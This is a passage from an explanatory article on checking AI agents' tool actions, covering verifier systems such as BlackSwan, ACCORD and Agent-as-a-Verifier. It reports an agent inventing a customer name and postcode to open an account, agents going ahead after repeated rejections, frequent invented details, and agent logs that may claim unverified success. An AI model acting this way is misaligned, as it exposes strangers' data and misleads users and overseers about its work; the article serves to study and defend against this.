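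When BlackSwan wrongly rejects an action, this usually delays the task rather than making it fail, because the agent can redraft. But after three redrafts it carries out the latest version even if a confirmed suspicion remains. ACCORD also limits the number of rejections, and Sah and colleagues' agents went ahead after three in a row. That happened in 28 conversations, only one of which succeeded. An agent that handles payments would do better to stop at that point, or to refuse as Guo and colleagues' trained model can. An agent can also ask the user, which is the only good option when the request is ambiguous and probing can't reveal what the user meant.

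#### Lookups that do harm

Read-only calls also have risks. In one test, a shop customer was reluctant to give identifying details, so the agent looked up an account under the invented name John Doe and the postcode 12345. The system accepted these details and gave the agent access. The lookup changed nothing in the database, but in a real shop it could have exposed a stranger's account.

That agent had no verifier, but one probably wouldn't have helped, because the verifier's instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. Sah and colleagues found invented or unsupported details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's shop conversations. They propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that hasn't already appeared in the session.

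### When looking is not enough

Some effects exist only after the action, such as the changes that hidden workflows trigger in ServiceNow. An agent can't discover them in advance with a read-only check unless it can read the rules that cause them. Facts can also change between the check and the action, for instance if another customer buys the last seat.

BlackSwan and Qu's method treat such gaps in opposite ways. BlackSwan doesn't block an action over a suspicion that no observation can settle. This keeps the agent from getting stuck over remote possibilities such as a network failure, but it also lets through any hidden effect that the model suspected but couldn't test. Qu's method blocks a plan when a fact is missing. This is safer for irreversible actions, but an agent could do little in a system whose rules it can't see.

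Checking each proposed change also can't catch a change that the agent never proposes. Omissions were the most common error for every agent that Oh and colleagues tested. BlackSwan therefore looks for unfinished parts of the task when the agent is about to finish. In one test, the user wanted to turn off the alarms for meetings that coworkers had cancelled by email. The agent had searched for "cancel meeting" and found two cancellations. BlackSwan flagged that another cancellation might be worded differently, tried other phrases, and found an email that said "Cannot make it." Across the challenge tasks, BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks, compared with 24.9 for ACCORD.

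An agent may also be unable to carry out a check, perhaps because a file is missing or a test won't run. The user then needs to know that the check wasn't done, because the work can look the same as if it had been.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects an agent's finished work. The system works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account, then tests each requirement on the files the agent left behind, running programs in a copy of the environment where necessary. It gives the verdict "unverified" if the only evidence for success is the agent's log, and it never counts a check it can't perform as a pass.

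Sun and colleagues used the combined system to choose among five attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it chose correctly on 30, while the same model chose correctly on 24 when it scored only the written record. The comparison somewhat favors the combined system, because it can rank several attempts equally and gets credit if any of the attempts tied for first succeeded.
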